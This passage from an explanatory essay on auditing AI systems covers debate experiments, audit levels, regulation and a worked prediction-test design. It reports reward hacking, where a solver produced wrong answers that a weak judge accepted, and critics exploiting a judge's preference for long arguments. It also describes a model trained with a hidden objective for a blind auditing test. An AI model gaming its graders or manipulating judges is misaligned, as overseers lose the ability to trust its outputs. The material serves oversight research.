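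The same caution led Alex to reject good advice. Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but the others distrusted the idea because it looked like a trick. A superhuman program's best moves may often look like tricks too. The liars also misjudged the game. All the advisers thought one queen move was strong, and aphyer tried to stop Alex playing it by falsely claiming to see a risk that the queen would be trapped. The risk turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a possible blunder.

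This is very weak evidence about superhuman advisers. The organiser ran no more than two games, and the computer played badly. The advisers were also not much better than Alex, and a superhuman adviser that was lying would be unlikely to rescue Alex by accident.

### Debates before human judges

Researchers have run larger experiments on debate. In many of the early ones, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and debate helped partly because they quoted the relevant passages. An expert facing a Go program has a different problem, because the expert can see the whole board but lacks the ability to judge it.

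In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. They did not hide a text from the judges. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false general belief about the subject.

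Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When people instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had merely lost confidence in false beliefs and guessed. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% for their final accuracy. The difference between this group and the single-adviser group could be due to chance.

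When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so experts could choose to act only on their confident verdicts. However, these experiments concerned facts that people could have looked up, and a superhuman system's errors may be harder to recognise.

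### Debates before weaker AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate with AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also had panels of AI judges discuss each debate. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had a wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true on panels of different models.

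In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest why the results vary. In their experiments, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. The judge can see the whole problem, as an expert can see the whole board. Its score reflects how well it recognises both right and wrong solutions. Under the main instructions, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the solution. It made no significant difference in the other two.

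Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is what an expert would want. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

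The critic's objections in these tasks were often easy to check. For example, a critic could name an input that made a program give the wrong output. A Go critic could show the moves that capture a group. But until the storm arrived, a critic of a hurricane forecast could only give reasons to doubt it.

None of these experiments used debaters trained to win. Training could make the critic better at finding errors or at manipulating the judge, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic whose reward rose when the solver's fell, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.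 The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Human judges have habits too, such as the public's trust in fluent explanations of a wrong skin diagnosis. An adviser rewarded for convincing experts could learn to exploit such habits.

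## What an independent expert audit would require

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on systems they had built or could easily obtain. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a retinal classifier needs experts with no stake in the product to examine it and report their findings in terms the hospital can act on. This is harder to arrange, partly because the experts often need access that only the developer can give.

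### Existing proposals

In medicine, the best-known procedure is the medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022. Auditors map how a system fits into patients' care and list the ways it could fail. They collect documents and data, then look for patterns in the system's errors, compare its accuracy across groups of patients and test inputs that are likely to make it fail. Finally, they decide how to reduce the risks and plan later checks. Clinicians are essential because they can judge which errors would harm a patient. The audit can expose a shortcut if the shortcut leads to wrong answers, but it does not explain how the system reaches correct answers. Its focus on errors is not surprising, since Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, who helped propose it, are critics of AI explanations.

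Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 |
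| 2 | Months | Some of the system's internal outputs, company records, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models' weights, any record or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at level 1 mostly trust what the company tells them about anything they cannot see, while those at level 4 assume that it may be actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

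A higher audit level gives more assurance that a company's claims about safety and security are true, but not that anybody understands a network's reasoning. For example, KataGo's weights and code are public, so anyone already has the technical access of a level 3 auditor, yet nobody has worked out how the network chooses its moves.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would make audits compulsory for the largest AI developers. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026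 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill would not cover a retinal classifier or a Go program, because it applies only to models that developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks, using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Even for covered models, the verifier would judge how the developer handles risk, and could do so without knowing how the model reasons.

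In a *Nature* column, the AI researcher Vinay Chaudhri proposed a "Sunstein test", in which an expert interviews an AI model to find out how well it understands a subject. According to a published reply, summarised in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, this is a good way to check technical proficiency, but it would leave a small elite to decide which AI tools deserve trust. The reply calls for panels of peers.

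That objection matters most when a judgement involves values. Go players and AI specialists are the right people to judge whether KataGo miscounts liberties. But patients also have a stake in whether a hospital should accept an unexplained classifier because it makes fewer mistakes, and ophthalmologists have no special authority over how much risk patients should accept.

A more basic problem with interviewing single-task systems is that most of them cannot talk. An examiner could instead interview the experts who claim to understand the system, much as Krenn and colleagues' referee questions a student. Fluent answers would not be enough, because the experts' account might not be faithful to how the system works.

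### What the law requires

Regulators have much more developed rules for showing that a system works than for showing that anyone understands it. The European Union's AI Act, which phases in its duties over several years, covers both. It classes many medical AI products as high-risk and requires their developers to achieve a suitable level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Developers also have to design the product so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

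An ophthalmologist could meet this standard of understanding without knowing how a retinal classifier works. It might be enough to know that the classifier's accuracy falls sharply on eyes with disease at the fovea and that such cases need a second opinion. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in some decisions about them, but that right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit decisions.

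In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a medical device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but the developer does not have to explain how the device's neural network produces its outputs. US law does require reviewable reasons for one exemption from device regulation. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians can qualify if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however intelligible it is.

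Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots or air traffic controllers need while working. The distinction is useful for any expert audit, since an explanation that a pilot can absorb in ten seconds will leave out most of what an investigator wants to know.

None of these rules requires testing whether experts can predict a system's answers. A developer can therefore comply by documenting performance, known limits and intended use, even if no expert can predict what the system will do with the next case.

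### Narrow systems under a halt to superintelligence

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence usually want to keep useful narrow systems. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, shows how they might do so. It does not define a narrow system. Instead, it mainly sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Below $10^{22}$ operations, developers need no approval or oversight.
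- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, they have to report the run in advance to a new international agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse a run if that access is inadequate, and can pause one that shows worrying capabilities.
- Above $10^{24}$, training is banned unless the agency authorises an exception.

Possible exceptions include medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Two-thirds of the agency's fifteen-member council must vote for an exception, and the agency's director-general must consider the activity safe.

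A typical retinal classifier would fall far below the first threshold. Suppose training takes 50 billion operations each time the network processes a photograph, and the network goes through Korot and colleagues' 173,819 photographs a hundred times. That comes to about $10^{18}$ operations, one ten-thousandth of the amount that would have to be reported.

The exemption is reasonable for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because a small classifier cannot plan to destroy humanity. But it is not evidence that the classifier is sound. The draft treaty sets no test of whether experts understand a system, even for the large medical models that would need a vote. Countries that adopted such a treaty would still need another way to check the narrow systems they kept using, and they might rely on those systems more heavily.

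### Access to the system

Several developers refused to share their models with the researchers who audited the skin-cancer classifiers. A refusal like this limits what auditors can find out, because different questions need different kinds of access:

| Question | What auditors need |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the system for each group of patients? | Its answers on cases that the auditors choose |
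| Can an opponent make it blunder? | The ability to run its network a very large number of times |
| Which visible features change its answer? | Usually the weights, in order to train a picture generator |
| Does it use the feature that an explanation names? | The weights, and permission to change internal activity |
| Could it have learned a shortcut? | The training data, and a record of how people collected them |
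| Can it handle events unlike those in its training? | The training code and data, and enough computing power to retrain it |

If a developer only lets auditors upload photographs to a website, they can't run most tests of the system's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A report on a classifier should at least list each refusal and the question it left unanswered. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require its verifiers to describe any material limit on their access.

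Developers may worry that auditors will leak their weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements should also prevent the company from watching the tests, because it could then adjust the next version to pass them. Another option is to run the audit inside sealed hardware that protects both sides' secrets. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The size limit matters less for a retinal classifier, which is far smaller than a general-purpose model.

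### Who chooses and pays the auditors

An auditor whose fee depends on the result has a reason to approve the system. Brundage and colleagues would forbid such fees, but they point out that an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a similar motive. They want companies to stop choosing and paying their own auditors directly, and call for urgent research on alternatives. Every developer could, for example, pay a fee to a regulator, which would assign auditors from an approved pool.

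The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their licensed verifier, but it would give verifiers a strong reason to be thorough. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A similar rule could work for medical classifiers, although it might encourage auditors to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

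Domain experts can have conflicts of interest too. Kramnik and the two dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit all had ties to the researchers. These ties do not make their work unreliable, but a hospital should not have to depend on experts recruited by the people whose method is being tested. In specialised fields, every leading expert may have ties to a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such experts could handle a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no financial stake in the company.

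### Experts paired with AI specialists

The audit needs both ophthalmologists and AI specialists. An ophthalmologist can notice that an altered photograph has thicker vessels, but may not know that the image generator tends to thicken vessels in every photograph. An AI specialist can switch off a feature inside the network, but may not realise that the feature tracks a camera setting used in only one clinic.

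Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire domain experts as subcontractors. For a single-task system, these experts should help choose the cases and decide what would count as evidence against an explanation, rather than only comment on results at the end. The team also needs somebody who knows where the data came from, as Google's panel did when it interpreted the pale ring around the cornea.

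The experts should record their predictions before each test. Otherwise they can find a reason for any result afterwards, as Google's panel did with the collarbone in X-rays. An independent organiser should hold the predictions, and the standard for passing should be fixed when they are recorded.

### Planted faults to measure the auditors

An audit may find no faults because the system is sound or because the auditors are not very good at finding them. To tell which, an organiser can test the auditors on copies of the system with known faults. For example, a developer could train one copy of a retinal classifier on photographs that are slightly brighter for men, so that it learns to use brightness to predict sex. The auditors should also receive unaltered copies, with none of the copies labelled, because otherwise they could score well by reporting a fault every time.

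Anthropic has tried a blind test of this kind on a language model. Its researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth failed, and it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that tests with planted faults can also show how much difference access makes.

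Planted faults give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If auditors find a share $s$ of the planted faults and also find $k$ real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

$$N = \frac{k}{s}$$

Suppose the auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones. Then $s = 0.6$ and $N = 10$, so they have probably missed about four. The estimate is imprecise because, with only 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%. Even auditors who found all 20 could say with 95% confidence only that they detect at least 86% of faults like these.

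The calculation also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. This is probably optimistic, because an organiser can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. Someone planning an audit of KataGo in 2020 probably would not have planted a weakness involving rings of stones. A high score therefore shows that the auditors can find familiar kinds of fault. If they score low, there is good reason to disregard a clean report.

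### A worked design

The following design tests whether a panel of ophthalmologists has learned how a retinal classifier behaves. It measures how well the panel can predict the classifier's outputs (simulatability) over a limited range of cases, then checks the panel's explanation against the network.

1. The developer hands over one fixed version of the classifier. An independent organiser collects photographs from a hospital that supplied no training data, runs the classifier on them and keeps its answers secret.
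2. The organiser randomly chooses two sets of 152 photographs. The panel discusses each photograph in the first set and predicts whether the classifier will answer "male" or "female".
3. The panel spends two weeks studying the classifier with AI specialists. It can use other photographs, altered images and experiments on the network's internal activity. It then writes down its explanation.
4. The panel predicts the answers for the second set. It can use its notes but not the classifier, or any program trained to imitate it.
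5. The panel predicts what will happen when the specialists change particular features inside the network, and the specialists then make the changes.

The number 152 comes from a standard formula. If the panel's accuracy is $p_1$ before studying and $p_2$ afterwards, the number of cases needed in each set is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

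where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_2 = 0.75$, the result is about 152. Smaller gains need far more cases, and telling 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 in each set.

If the panel predicted 91 answers correctly before studying and 114 afterwards, it would have improved by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 26. The result would be statistically significant, but it would not yet show that the panel had learned about *this classifier*. The panel might simply have become better at telling men's retinas from women's. Suppose its members learned to do this with 66% accuracy, as the ophthalmologists in the teaching experiment did, and the classifier is right 86.5% of the time. If their mistakes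 were unrelated, the panel's answers would match the classifier's with probability

$$0.66 \times 0.865 + 0.34 \times 0.135 \approx 0.62$$

The panel could therefore rise from guessing to 62% without knowing anything about the network.

To separate the two kinds of learning, a second panel would study the same photographs for the same length of time but see each patient's recorded sex instead of the classifier's answers. If the first panel then predicted the classifier no better than the second, it would have learned about retinas and little else during its two weeks with the classifier. The organiser could also recruit many experts to work alone instead of in two panels, which would show whether the result holds for experts in general. This needs more predictions because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each expert made 16 predictions and the correlation between them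 were 0.05, the number of predictions needed in each group would rise by a factor of $1 + 15 \times 0.05 = 1.75$, to 266.

The organiser should separately score how well the panel predicts the classifier's mistakes, because a panel that has only learned the task will predict them badly. At this error rate, the classifier would make only about 21 mistakes on an ordinary set of 152 photographs. To collect 152 mistakes, the organiser would have to run it on about 1,130 photographs of patients whose sex is known.

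The same design could work for Go if the panel had to say which of two plausible moves KataGo would choose. The organiser should include some positions where strong players disagree with KataGo, because easy positions would reveal little about how well the panel understands it.

### What passing would allow the panel to say

A panel that passed could say, for example, "After two weeks of study, we predicted 75% of this version's answers on photographs from this hospital, give or take 7 points, compared with 60% before." If it had also beaten the second panel, it could add that the improvement came from studying the classifier. If the experiments on the network had come out as predicted, it could name the features they confirmed.

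The panel could not claim to understand the classifier's reasoning as a whole, because a quarter of the answers would still have surprised it. It also could not rule out rare faults like KataGo's trouble with rings, so the audit would need to include a separate adversarial search and report how much effort went into it.

Any statement of this kind should lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every certificate name the version and settings it covers and expire automatically after an important change. For an image classifier, replacing the camera may be as important a change as updating the weights.

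Auditors would not have to repeat the prediction test after every update. They could run the old and new versions on the same photographs and count how often the answers differ. If the versions differ on 4% of the photographs, a panel's predictions that were 75% accurate for the old version would be at least 71% accurate for the new one on the same photographs. If they differ on 20%, that minimum falls to 55%, and the panel should take the test again. The specialists should still repeat the experiments on the system's internal activity, because the new version may give the same answers for different reasons.

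### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

AI specialists, secure access and retrained copies with planted faults would probably cost more than the experts' time, especially in medicine. The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit took about a minute and a half per pair of images. At that speed, each ophthalmologist could predict 304 answers in less than eight hours, after the two weeks of study. Go players would need about 51 hours at ten minutes per position. Even if the total reached $450,000, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' range for a level 1 audit, a classifier that screened a million people would cost only 45 cents per patient to audit. The same sum would be hard to justify for a free Go program or a classifier used in one clinic. A sensible regulator would require the full audit only where many people depend on a system and its errors can do serious harm.

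Secrecy is a weaker objection, because developers can let auditors work with the weights and still protect them. The public may still have to rely on a redacted report. If so, someone other than the developer should choose the redactions, and the report should always include the auditors' scores, including their success with planted faults. The test photographs must also stay secret, or developers could train the next version on them.

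False assurance is the most serious problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A hospital may read "passed an expert audit" as "experts understand this system", and its doctors may then check the answers less carefully. Publishing narrow statements with numbers would reduce this risk, but many people would see only the certificate, so auditors would do better to issue no general certificate of understanding. They could instead publish the prediction score, the confirmed features, the faults they found and the share of planted faults they missed, and let the hospital decide whether that is enough for its intended use.
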